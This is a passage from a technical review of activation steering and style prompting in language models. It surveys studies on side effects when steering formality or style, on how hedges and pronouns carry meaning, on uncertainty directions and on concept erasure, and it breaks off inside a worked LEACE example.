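The forecast is

effect of i on j ∝ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

It estimates what the steering direction becomes a few layers later and checks whether the result looks like more or less of the other behaviour.

Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged and activations have only two numbers. The steering directions are (0.8, 0.6) for thoroughness and (−0.6, 0.8) for uncertainty, and their probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The forecast effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty is (0.8, 0.6) · (0, 1) = 0.6, while the forecast effect of steering uncertainty on thoroughness is (−0.6, 0.8) · (1, 0) = −0.6. The cosine between the directions is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which would suggest no interference, and it cannot predict opposite effects because it has the same value whichever style is steered.

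The researchers trained the probes and the matrix on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. To test the forecasts, they held out one behaviour at a time and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
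| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does better than the cosine but remains far below the ceiling. These results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Over all 67 behaviours, the correlations were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27.

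Ong and colleagues emphasise that, for the largest effects it predicted, the forecast was right about whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68 to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58%. But the cosine was right in 66 to 75% of its own largest predictions, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. The cosine can do this well because most pairs of behaviours that affect each other do so in the same direction.

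Some behaviours change easily whatever the editor steers, and a list of these identified the largest side effects more accurately than the forecast did. Making that list requires measurements from many other edits, while the forecast needs none. The forecast is therefore an easy way to choose what to test, but an editor worried about a particular side effect would still have to steer the model and measure that effect.

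### Style prompts have side effects too

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found similar side effects without editing a model's internals. They surveyed 125 papers on chatbots and took the style words that researchers most often put in prompts. The final 13 were efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring.

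They tested eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini, on requests people sent to chatbots and on opening lines from everyday conversations. Each model answered once with a neutral prompt and five times with a prompt that added a style instruction, such as "Please be friendly in your response." A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each styled answer with the neutral one on all 13 styles, choosing which was more professional, which was more caring, and so on.

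Longer answers can seem more helpful or expert whatever their style, so Cho and colleagues controlled for length. For each message, they generated five neutral answers without a length limit and averaged their word counts. They then asked for about that many words in both the neutral and the styled prompts. They dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from the list because these styles are about length. An earlier version of the paper was titled *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*.

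If a friendly prompt had no effect on professionalism, the friendly answer would seem more professional than the neutral one about 50% of the time. On average, the win rate for a style the prompt had not asked for differed from 50% by 16.6 percentage points. The average for individual models and types of conversation ranged from 7.8 to 22.3 points. In everyday conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, friendly answers beat neutral ones on professionalism 37.6% of the time.

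These shifts came from ordinary prompts, so leakage also happens without internal edits. Replacing a steering vector with a written instruction will probably still change other traits.

The 16.6-point figure includes unsurprising shifts, such as friendly answers also seeming caring. Cho and colleagues reserve the term "side effect" for significant shifts in the opposite direction to what the similarity of the two style words would suggest. The judge also had to choose a winner every time, so a tiny difference could produce a large shift in win rate if it always favoured the same answer. Win rates measure how consistently a trait changes, not how much, so 16.6 points cannot be compared with a quarter of a point on Ong and colleagues' scale.

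A second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the first on 76% of comparisons. The two judges' results correlated at 0.98 when the researchers averaged the choices into win rates. No people checked the judges' choices.

Prompting for one style also affected others asymmetrically. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful answers made them seem more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them seem less helpful. On practical tasks, asking for expert answers made them seem more curious, but asking for curious answers made them seem less expert.

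### Four attempted repairs

Cho and colleagues then tried to undo one shift for each model and type of conversation, such as the loss of professionalism in friendly answers. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** ask for both styles, as in "Please be friendly but professional", or for one without the other.
- **Steering:** keep the original prompt and add a vector for the affected style, or subtract it if the style had become too strong.
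- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** train the model to prefer answers from the combined prompt over answers from the original one.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** train the model to reproduce answers from the combined prompt.

| Method | Change in the requested style | Improvement in the affected style | Requested style lost | Affected style repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 points | +28.5 points | 12.5% | 87.5% |
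| Steering | −21.9 points | +19.2 points | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO | −26.9 points | +29.8 points | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| SFT | −22.1 points | +26.6 points | 16.7% | 83.3% |

A requested style counts as lost if its win rate crossed to the undesired side of 50%. An affected style counts as repaired if its win rate ended on the desired side.

Every method of restoring a style that had been lost weakened the requested style on average. In one of the worst cases, Llama 3.1 8B became less informative when asked to be curious. Restoring informativeness lowered the win rate for curiosity from 87% to 67% with prompting and to between 47% and 49% with the other methods. But the requested style did not always weaken. When Gemma-4-E4B became less efficient when asked to be an expert, restoring efficiency with prompting or SFT left its expertise almost unchanged, and doing so with DPO increased it.

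Prompting did best on three of the four measures, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Its averages include two models that the researchers could use only through their makers' services, and so could not steer or train. DPO and SFT used answers produced by prompting as training data, so they partly imitated it. Cho and colleagues chose the best layer for steering but do not describe tuning the strength, which heavily affects the results.

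### Steering against prompting on 500 concepts

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest comparison of steering with prompting. It uses a set of tests called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two are kinds of prompt, and two are kinds of fine-tuning.

The targets are 500 concepts from a catalogue of sparse autoencoder features, and they include more than styles. In the training examples, the model brings a concept into its answers even when this makes them somewhat less coherent. If an edit meant to change formality also introduced a new topic, that would count as leakage, but here a new topic can be the intended effect. The results are therefore better evidence about steering in general than about steering style.

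SteerScope has 15 metrics. One scores how clearly an answer expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, covering areas such as relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics and following detailed instructions. Several of these cover safety and reliability, such as social bias and refusals of harmless requests. The other three metrics measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training examples.

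To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues divide the decline in each metric by the length of its scale and take the average:

side effect = average of (score before − score after) / length of scale

The subtraction is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. A result of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their scales. A serious decline in one metric may barely affect this average. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale and the other ten metrics don't change, the result is only 0.2 / 11 = 0.018. Improvements in some metrics can also cancel out declines in others.

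On both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. One of the strongest, A-PSR, is trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt by editing every layer. At the steering strength that gave its best overall result, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

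To check whether the result depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally, the researchers recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights heavily favored a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect might therefore find a method that works better than prompting.

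The next table gives results for Gemma-2-9B from a smaller test, with English prompts and 50 concepts. All the scores are on two-point scales.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that a model wrote for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
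| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The difference of means, the standard way to find a style direction, gave less than half the gain of the model-written prompt and lost about ten times as much relevance. But Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models because three of the other methods had used that layer before. The simpler methods might do better at other layers.

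The finding that prompting beats steering also depends on a well-worded prompt. The headline comparison uses the model-written prompts. The fixed prompt, with its instruction to include the concept even if the answer stops making sense, reduced relevance far more than A-PSR did, for almost the same gain.

Side effects also tended to be larger in other languages. When asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the smaller model expressed the concept about as strongly as in English under most methods. But of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, 11 reduced relevance more than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. Testing a direction only in English could therefore understate its side effects.

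Together with Xu and Sheng's results, this makes a good prompt the sensible first choice for a single style. But these results don't show whether a prompt or a direction changes claims less, because none of these teams used both to bring out the same style equally strongly and then checked the same claims in both sets of answers.

### How much the scores reveal about meaning

Ong and colleagues come closest to measuring the strength of claims. Four of the behaviours they study concern it: disclosing uncertainty, keeping claims within the evidence, caution about numbers and care in claiming causes. Disclosed uncertainty increased when they steered towards thoroughness, so the steering may have changed the meaning.

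But their judge scores a whole answer on how explicitly the model states its confidence, doubts and gaps in knowledge. Adding "I'm not certain about the dosage" would raise that score even if every other claim stayed the same, and changing one "may reduce" to "reduces" in a long answer might not affect it. The score for keeping claims within the evidence is more promising, because it should fall when a model overstates what it knows. The researchers have released the full matrices, so others can look up how steering towards humour or simplicity affects that score.

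Cho and colleagues did not score certainty, but they compared answers from Gemma-4-E4B for two of the shifts to see what the added styles consist of. Friendly answers contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", but also reassurance, offers of help and good wishes. Expert answers added mechanisms, alternatives and unusual cases. Because the answers had to be about the same length, these additions probably displaced something else. This is direct evidence that style prompts change content as well as wording, though it comes from only two examples on one small model.

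SteerScope is the least informative about meaning. Yang and colleagues tell the relevance judge to consider only whether an answer is on topic, and the fluency judge to consider only fluency. An answer with "reduces" in place of "may reduce" could get full marks from both. The knowledge and truthfulness tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers read the model's choice from the probabilities of the options, so the model never writes a sentence in which it could overstate a claim.

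None of the three studies measures whom a pronoun refers to. The closest is Ong and colleagues' "ownership taking" score, which is higher when the model accepts responsibility for a customer's problem in the first person instead of passing it to someone else. This score could detect a change from "they will fix this" to "I will fix this", but probably not a change from "people" to "you" in a sentence about migraines.

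## Are certainty and pronoun use style or meaning?

Certainty and pronoun use are matters of both style and meaning. How often a text uses words such as "may" and "you" helps show what kind of text it is, but adding or removing even one of these words can change what a sentence claims, or about whom. Experiments on certainty suggest that style and meaning are also hard to separate inside a model, because pushing a model to sound less sure makes it refuse more questions. There is less evidence about pronouns.

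### Markers of style

Linguists use the word "register" for the kind of language that suits a situation, such as a phone call or a legal document. In 1988, Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical features in a large collection of English speech and writing, then used a statistical method, factor analysis, to find which features rise and fall together. Biber and Egbert (2024) summarise the results in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*. The strongest pattern is a scale from "involved" to "informational" language. Involved texts have many contractions, hedges (words such as "maybe" that soften a claim) and first- and second-person pronouns. Informational texts have many nouns, long words and prepositions. On this scale, face-to-face conversation scores about 35, personal letters about 20 and academic prose about −15.

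Nearly all later studies of this kind, including those of Korean, Somali and Czech, found a similar pattern. Biber and Egbert consider it a strong candidate for a universal of language.

The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* lists how closely each feature follows the pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a negative number means the feature becomes rarer. Second-person pronouns score 0.86, first-person pronouns 0.74, general hedges 0.58, modal verbs of possibility 0.50 and nouns −0.80. Third-person pronouns and the past tense belong together in a different pattern because stories use both.

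Academics hedge too, but with different words from those people use in conversation. "Seem" and "appear", for example, belong to a small, weak group of features that Biber labelled "academic hedge". A formality edit that affected only style would therefore replace "I guess" with a formal hedge of similar strength, such as "it would appear that", rather than delete it.

Psychologists have also treated these words as style. In *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, Chung and Pennebaker (2007) look for a person's style in pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. English has fewer than 400 such words, but they make up more than half of everyday speech. Pennebaker told The Austin Chronicle that these words are "a matter of style, like posture".

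Chung and Pennebaker imagine three people giving their opinion of ice cream. One says, "I'd have to say that I like ice cream", another calls the experience of eating it "certainly quite satisfactory", and the third says, "Yummy. Good stuff." They say all three people are saying essentially the same thing, and the first is just "a bit tentative". But a tentative speaker commits to less than one who says "certainly", so this difference in style is also a difference in certainty. The first speaker is also the only one who says who likes the ice cream, by using "I".

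### Part of the meaning

Chung and Pennebaker also explain why pronouns are more than style. "I can't believe that he gave it to her" is a perfectly normal sentence, but listeners can't understand it unless they know who "he" and "her" are and what "it" is. Articles can depend on shared knowledge too. "He gave her the ring" suggests that the listener already knows which ring, while "he gave her a ring" does not. (Determiners such as "the" are the style that Anand and colleagues grouped with certainty in iBERT's sense 7.)

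*Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) makes the classic argument that hedges affect meaning. Lakoff argued that many sentences are true to a degree, rather than simply true or false as logicians usually treat them, and that words such as "very" change the degree. In Lakoff's rough example, if John is 5 feet 9 inches, "John is tall" is true to degree 0.55, but "John is very tall" is true only to degree 0.2.

Linguists often distinguish hedges that change the claim from hedges that change the speaker's commitment to it. "The drug sort of works" describes a weak effect. "I think the drug works" describes the full effect, but the speaker is less sure of it. The second kind is harder to classify as style or meaning, because removing "I think" leaves the claim the same but might change whether a doctor prescribes the drug.

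Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define this effect in terms of the listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − probability that a listener gives the claim, after hearing it worded this way

Suppose people who read "The drug may reduce how often people get migraines" think there is a 50% chance that it does, while people who read "The drug reduces how often people get migraines" think there is a 90% chance. The verbal uncertainty is 0.5 for the first sentence and 0.1 for the second. An edit that drops "may" therefore changes what readers believe, raising their estimate of the chance that the drug works by 40 percentage points.

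Changing pronouns can also change meaning. If a patient writes, "I stopped taking the tablets because they made me dizzy," a more formal version might be "The tablets cause dizziness." This removes all three pronouns and any mention of the patient, which turns one person's experience into a general claim about the drug. Other pronoun changes affect formality but barely affect meaning. "When one drives at night, one sees less" and "When you drive at night, you see less" mean almost the same thing, because "you" here refers to anyone. Counting pronouns can't distinguish these two kinds of change.

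### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that controls verbal uncertainty. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions from three datasets, using a prompt that encouraged the models to express doubt. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored how uncertain each answer sounded. The researchers then took the questions whose answers sounded most and least uncertain and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

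From the middle layers on, the two groups of questions separated clearly, and the directions from the three datasets were similar. Adding the direction made all three models sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure.

However, the direction may represent more than wording. The researchers compared different questions, not two phrasings of the same answer. Questions that make a model hesitate are probably more obscure, so the direction may partly represent how well the model knows the subject. "I don't know" also scores as very uncertain on this measure, so the direction may mix hedging with refusing to answer.

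To estimate how unsure the models really were, the researchers asked each question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. If ten answers all mean "Bournemouth", the entropy is 0. If five mean "Bournemouth" and five mean "Poole", it is 0.69, and if all ten name different towns, it is 2.30.

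How unsure the models' answers sounded was only loosely related to how much they varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 and 0.38 on two datasets and 0.05 on a third, PopQA. For the 70B version, it was 0.71, 0.49 and 0.59. Part of the mismatch comes from measuring variation by entropy, which is zero when every answer is "I don't know", even though those answers sound very unsure. This matters most where refusals are common, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions. But Mistral 7B refused only 15% of them, and its correlation was still just 0.15.

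The mismatch was also useful for detecting wrong answers. For every model and dataset, a classifier that used both kinds of uncertainty did better than one that used semantic entropy alone.

### What steering did to wrong answers

Ji and colleagues then steered the models to sound as unsure as they were. With both kinds of uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength was

a = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

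up to a fixed maximum. For a question with a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.2, a is 0.6. If the model already sounds more doubtful than it is, a is set to 0. They steered only when a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong.

The table gives averages over the three datasets. Before steering, almost all wrong answers were confident, so the researchers treated all of them as confident.

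| Model | Wrong and confident, before → after | All wrong answers, after | Correct, before → after | Refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

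Confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B. About 3.4 points of the drop came from hedging answers that were still wrong, and the other 6.7 came from giving fewer wrong answers. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, more than wrong answers fell, because the model also gave slightly fewer correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, hedging accounted for more than half of the drop in confident wrong answers.

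Steering did not make any of the models more accurate. It also lost some correct answers because semantic entropy is a noisy measure. If a model adds different details to the same correct answer each time, the answers can seem to differ in meaning, and steering then makes the model refuse.

A refusal differs from an answer in content as well as tone, so this direction affects both how sure an answer sounds and whether the user gets one. Ong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered a model towards disclosing uncertainty and it became less thorough.

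Some of the improvement came from disturbing the activations in any direction. On NQ-Open, one of the three datasets, random vectors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real direction lowered it to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors, almost as low as the 19.0% with the real direction. The increase in hedging, however, did depend on the direction. The average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers on NQ-Open rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the real direction, but only to 0.38 with random vectors.

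### Twenty features behind "might"

Ji and colleagues' questions have right answers, but nothing in a question determines how sure the model ought to sound. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses short stories in which logic does determine this. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil *might* be in the blue one, and writing "is" would be a mistake rather than a choice of style.

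On 300 stories that left the answer open, Qwen3-4B was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence about the object, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from a small number of active features. They searched layers 20 to 29 for features that were more active in the open stories and also pushed the model towards "might" or "could". The second condition matters because, as Arad and colleagues found, a feature that responds to something may not help produce it.

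Raising the 20 features that best met both conditions to 2.5 times their original activity corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. Setting them to zero made the model write "is" or "did" in all 206 open stories it had answered correctly. Removing random features made almost no difference, and neither did removing the top 20 features for certainty in stories with a definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model makes confident statements by default, supported by many features, and that a small group of features has to override this default.

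These features affect more than the choice of English modal verbs. Tripling their activity changed 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers to "I don't know". It also raised accuracy on the open stories from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. But it corrected only one of 241 overconfident ratings, because the model already gave the top rating a probability of about 95%.

It is less clear whether the features represent the evidence in the story or only the wording the model is about to use. When the model was wrongly certain, the evidence was as incomplete as in the other open stories, yet features specific to uncertainty made up only 17% of total feature activity, compared with 30% when the model answered correctly. The features therefore seem to follow the model's answer more closely than the evidence. The model may also have misunderstood those stories, in which case the features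 could represent what it had concluded.

The researchers then held the same 20 features at high values while the model answered questions about whether something was possible. The answers changed in several ways:

- Asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, the model wrote that someone "could" do so instead of "can".
- Asked about chopping a carrot with a sword, it replaced "it's certainly possible" with "an unusual and impractical scenario".
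- Asked about eating soup with a bucket, it stopped saying that someone technically could and described the question as "a bit of a playful or hypothetical one".

The first change is small enough to pass as style. The second introduces a new claim, because something can be possible but impractical. In the third, the model comments on the question instead of answering it. Counting modal verbs from a word list would detect the first change but could miss the other two, which affect the content more. These are three examples from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they don't show how common each kind of change is.

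### How sure readers think a model is

Readers may also misjudge how sure a model is. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied this in seven languages. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence, then asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to give its own answer. They collected ratings of 80 answers per language and kept seven to ten raters for each.

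On average, a rater's range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Averaged over all levels of confidence, the ranges ran from 34% to 60% in Japanese and from 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the most doubtful answers as more certain than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower ratings. But the phrases varied by language, which may explain some of these differences.

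A hedge therefore has a meaning, but a vague one. An edit that replaces "probably" with "perhaps" generally makes readers less confident in the claim, but no single number describes how much less.

Terranova and colleagues also tested how well different signs of confidence predict whether a model is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They compared 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the models gave to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated its answer over ten attempts, then by its hedges, which the researchers converted into probabilities using the human ratings. Percentages the models stated in words were the worst calibrated, which fits the poor results for confidence ratings in Qwen3-4B. On questions without answer options, hedges and token probabilities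 were both poor, though hedges did slightly better, with an average error of 0.49 compared with 0.54.

"Certainty" can mean how consistently a model answers, how it words its answer, or what a reader infers from that answer. Only the wording could reasonably count as style. Editing the wording will usually change what readers infer, whether or not the answer is any more likely to be correct.

### How unedited models change certainty

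Belem and colleagues found that models often changed the certainty of a sentence without any internal edit. They compared plain paraphrasing with rewriting in a particular style. The models rewrote scientific findings in the style of a *New York Times* report and radiology findings in simple language for patients. The table shows how often the rewritten sentence was more or less certain than the original.

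| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Asking for a news style increased the changes in all five models, while asking for simple language reduced them in four, so the effect on certainty depends on the style requested. The Claude and Gemini models tended to use phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "We find". Replacing "We find" with "Researchers have discovered" both removes a pronoun and strengthens the claim.

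Belem and colleagues also gave the same judge news sentences that people had written about the same findings, and it found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of them. This suggests that the models aren't just imitating journalists, who hedge less than scientists. The comparison is rough, because journalists may have had other information and different aims.

Changes can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% were after five. Random word choice doesn't explain the changes, because they became more common when the models always chose the most likely next word. The models' own opinions don't seem to explain them either, because whether a model agreed with a scientific claim had almost no correlation with how it changed the claim's certainty.

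### How unedited models change pronouns

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared edits by models with edits by people. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

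When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and determiners by 25 to 50%, and used 57 to 90% more adjectives. Even when asked for only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. The students had received the same comments but typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

One student began, "In today's age, we are always looking for the 'next thing'". Gemini expanded the essay and replaced this with a remark about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement", which leaves out who is pursuing it. Another student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

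The percentages for pronouns don't show how often the meaning changed. A model that replaces "it" with "the technology" removes a pronoun but still refers to the same thing, and may make the reference clearer. Abdulhai and colleagues give some evidence that references to people also disappear. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on a chatbot had about half as many pronouns as essays by people without one, and fewer arguments based on personal experience.

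### When is an internal component to blame?

Unedited models often change certainty, so a change after an internal edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it. Suppose someone steers a model towards a news style while it paraphrases scientific findings, and certainty changes in 60% of the results. If the same model changes certainty in 48% without steering, the edit added 12 percentage points, and steering with a random vector might have added some of those too.

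Even then, the component might not be the cause. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for a news style in the prompt added 27 points to its rate of certainty changes. If an internal edit that produces an equally strong news style adds about as many points, the certainty changes probably come with the style, whether it is produced by a prompt or an internal edit. Only changes beyond that would be due to the component.

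But a high baseline doesn't rule out a component as the cause either, since the component an editor wants to change could be what makes the unedited model drop a "may". Mazzaccara and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. If a model hedges only when a few features override a confident default, anything that weakens those features during rewriting would remove hedges. They did not test rewriting, so this is only a guess.

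These baselines don't apply to iBERT's senses 6 and 7, because iBERT doesn't write text.

There is less evidence on pronouns than on certainty. Researchers have edited certainty directly and examined the answers. For pronouns, Abdulhai and colleagues counted words in the output of unedited models. Hewitt and colleagues edited a component that affects pronouns, but they measured gender bias, not whom the pronouns referred to.

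A better test would steer formality while a model rewrites short texts that make clear who did what, such as a complaint about a broken parcel involving a customer, a driver and a shop. Readers of each version would say who broke the parcel and who promised a refund. If a formal version had half as many pronouns but readers gave the same answers, the edit would have changed only the style.

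## Why does a style direction carry other content?

A style direction can carry other content for at least four reasons. The texts used to find the direction may differ in more than style. The model may have learned from its training data that two properties go together. It may have too few dimensions to represent the properties separately. Later layers may also change other properties in response to an edit that changed only style. All four can have the same effect on the output, such as making text steered toward formality also sound more certain.

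### A formality direction with certainty in it

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, the first for formality and the second for certainty. Formal texts have a formality of 2 and informal ones 0. Confident texts have a certainty of 2 and hedged ones 0. A researcher collects eight texts:

| | Confident | Hedged | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 3 texts | 1 text | (2, 1.5) |
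| Informal | 1 text | 3 texts | (0, 0.5) |

The difference between the averages is (2, 1), which is half a unit of certainty for every unit of formality. Dividing it by its length, √5, gives the direction r = (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45).

Steering along r at a strength of 4 adds 3.58 to formality and 1.79 to certainty. Removing r also affects both. For a formal and very confident text at (2, 3), the amount along r is (4 + 3)/√5 = 3.13, and subtracting it gives

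(2, 3) − (2.8, 1.4) = (−0.8, 1.6)

The edit nearly halved certainty and pushed formality past zero because what it removed as formality included some of the text's certainty. Removing the direction (1, 0) would have left (0, 3), with certainty unchanged.

The model in this example keeps formality and certainty perfectly separate. The choice of texts alone mixed them.

### Four causes

Mismatched texts cause the same problem in real models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests directions for ten concepts, built once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the steering score of one averaging method fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its direction had a cosine similarity of up to 0.849 with the topic direction. Subtracting the topic part raised the score to 0.583.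 In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows an age direction that also changes gender because most of the old people in the examples used to build it were men.

Matching formal and informal sentences for certainty may not be enough to separate formality from certainty if the model has learned to associate them. Formal and informal writing differ in how often they hedge, so a model predicts the next word better if it adjusts the probability of hedging words in formal text. Its activations for a formal sentence may then partly represent the level of certainty typical of formal writing, even if that sentence is no more certain than its informal partner.

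A style direction may also overlap with others for lack of space. If an activation is a sum of feature directions and the model has more features than dimensions (called "superposition"), the directions can't all be at right angles. For example, three features spread as far apart as possible in two dimensions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Adding one unit of the first then lowers the readings for the other two by half a unit each.

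Real models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so accidental overlap should produce many tiny side effects rather than one large effect on certainty. But strong steering would magnify all of these side effects.

Later layers can mix properties that were separate at the edited layer. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds max(0, formality − 2) to certainty. Raising formality from 1 to 2 has no effect on certainty, but raising it from 2 to 5 adds 3. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes properties that are independent in the data from directions that don't interact in the model's computation. It also points out that a model may normally offset interactions between directions. An edit that moves one direction without triggering the offset could expose an interaction that never appears with ordinary text.

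Different experiments could identify each cause:

| Possible cause of the extra certainty | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast texts | Rebuild the direction from texts matched for certainty | Most of the leakage disappears |
| Training data | Train similar models with and without the correlation | Leakage follows the correlation, even with matched texts |
| Too few dimensions | Compare narrower and wider models | Leakage affects many unrelated properties and shrinks in wider models |
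| Later layers | Read certainty right after the edit and at every later layer | Certainty is unchanged at first and rises later |

More than one test could come out positive. For example, a model might learn from its training data to link formality with certainty, and store that link in a later layer. Reading certainty layer by layer would locate the link, but tracing it to the training data would require retraining the model. The training data is the hardest of the four causes to test because retraining takes a lot of compute.

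Another test is to steer one direction while holding a second fixed. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), a study of how models use information in a prompt, added one direction while continuously projecting a second out of the residual stream. The added direction kept its effect in three of four cases, so it mostly did not depend on the second. For style, researchers could steer formality while holding the activations constant along a certainty direction. If the text still sounded more certain, steering formality must have caused this through something other than that direction.

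### What concept erasure proves

Researchers sometimes want to remove a property completely, such as gender from the vectors a hiring program uses. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of that property.

One half of the proof shows that if the formal and informal texts have the same average, a linear classifier can do no better than giving every text the same output. The classifier's average output over the formal texts equals its output for the average formal text, and likewise for the informal texts. Replacing each group's outputs with their average never increases the error under the standard (convex) measures. When the two averages are identical, this replacement gives every text the same output.

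Many edits make the averages equal. The LEACE method finds the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For a label with two values it moves every vector along the difference between the two averages, which is (2, 1) in the example. For the eight texts, its formula comes to

h' = h − (formality − 1) × (1, 0.5)

| Text | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, confident (3) | (2, 2) | (1, 1.5) |
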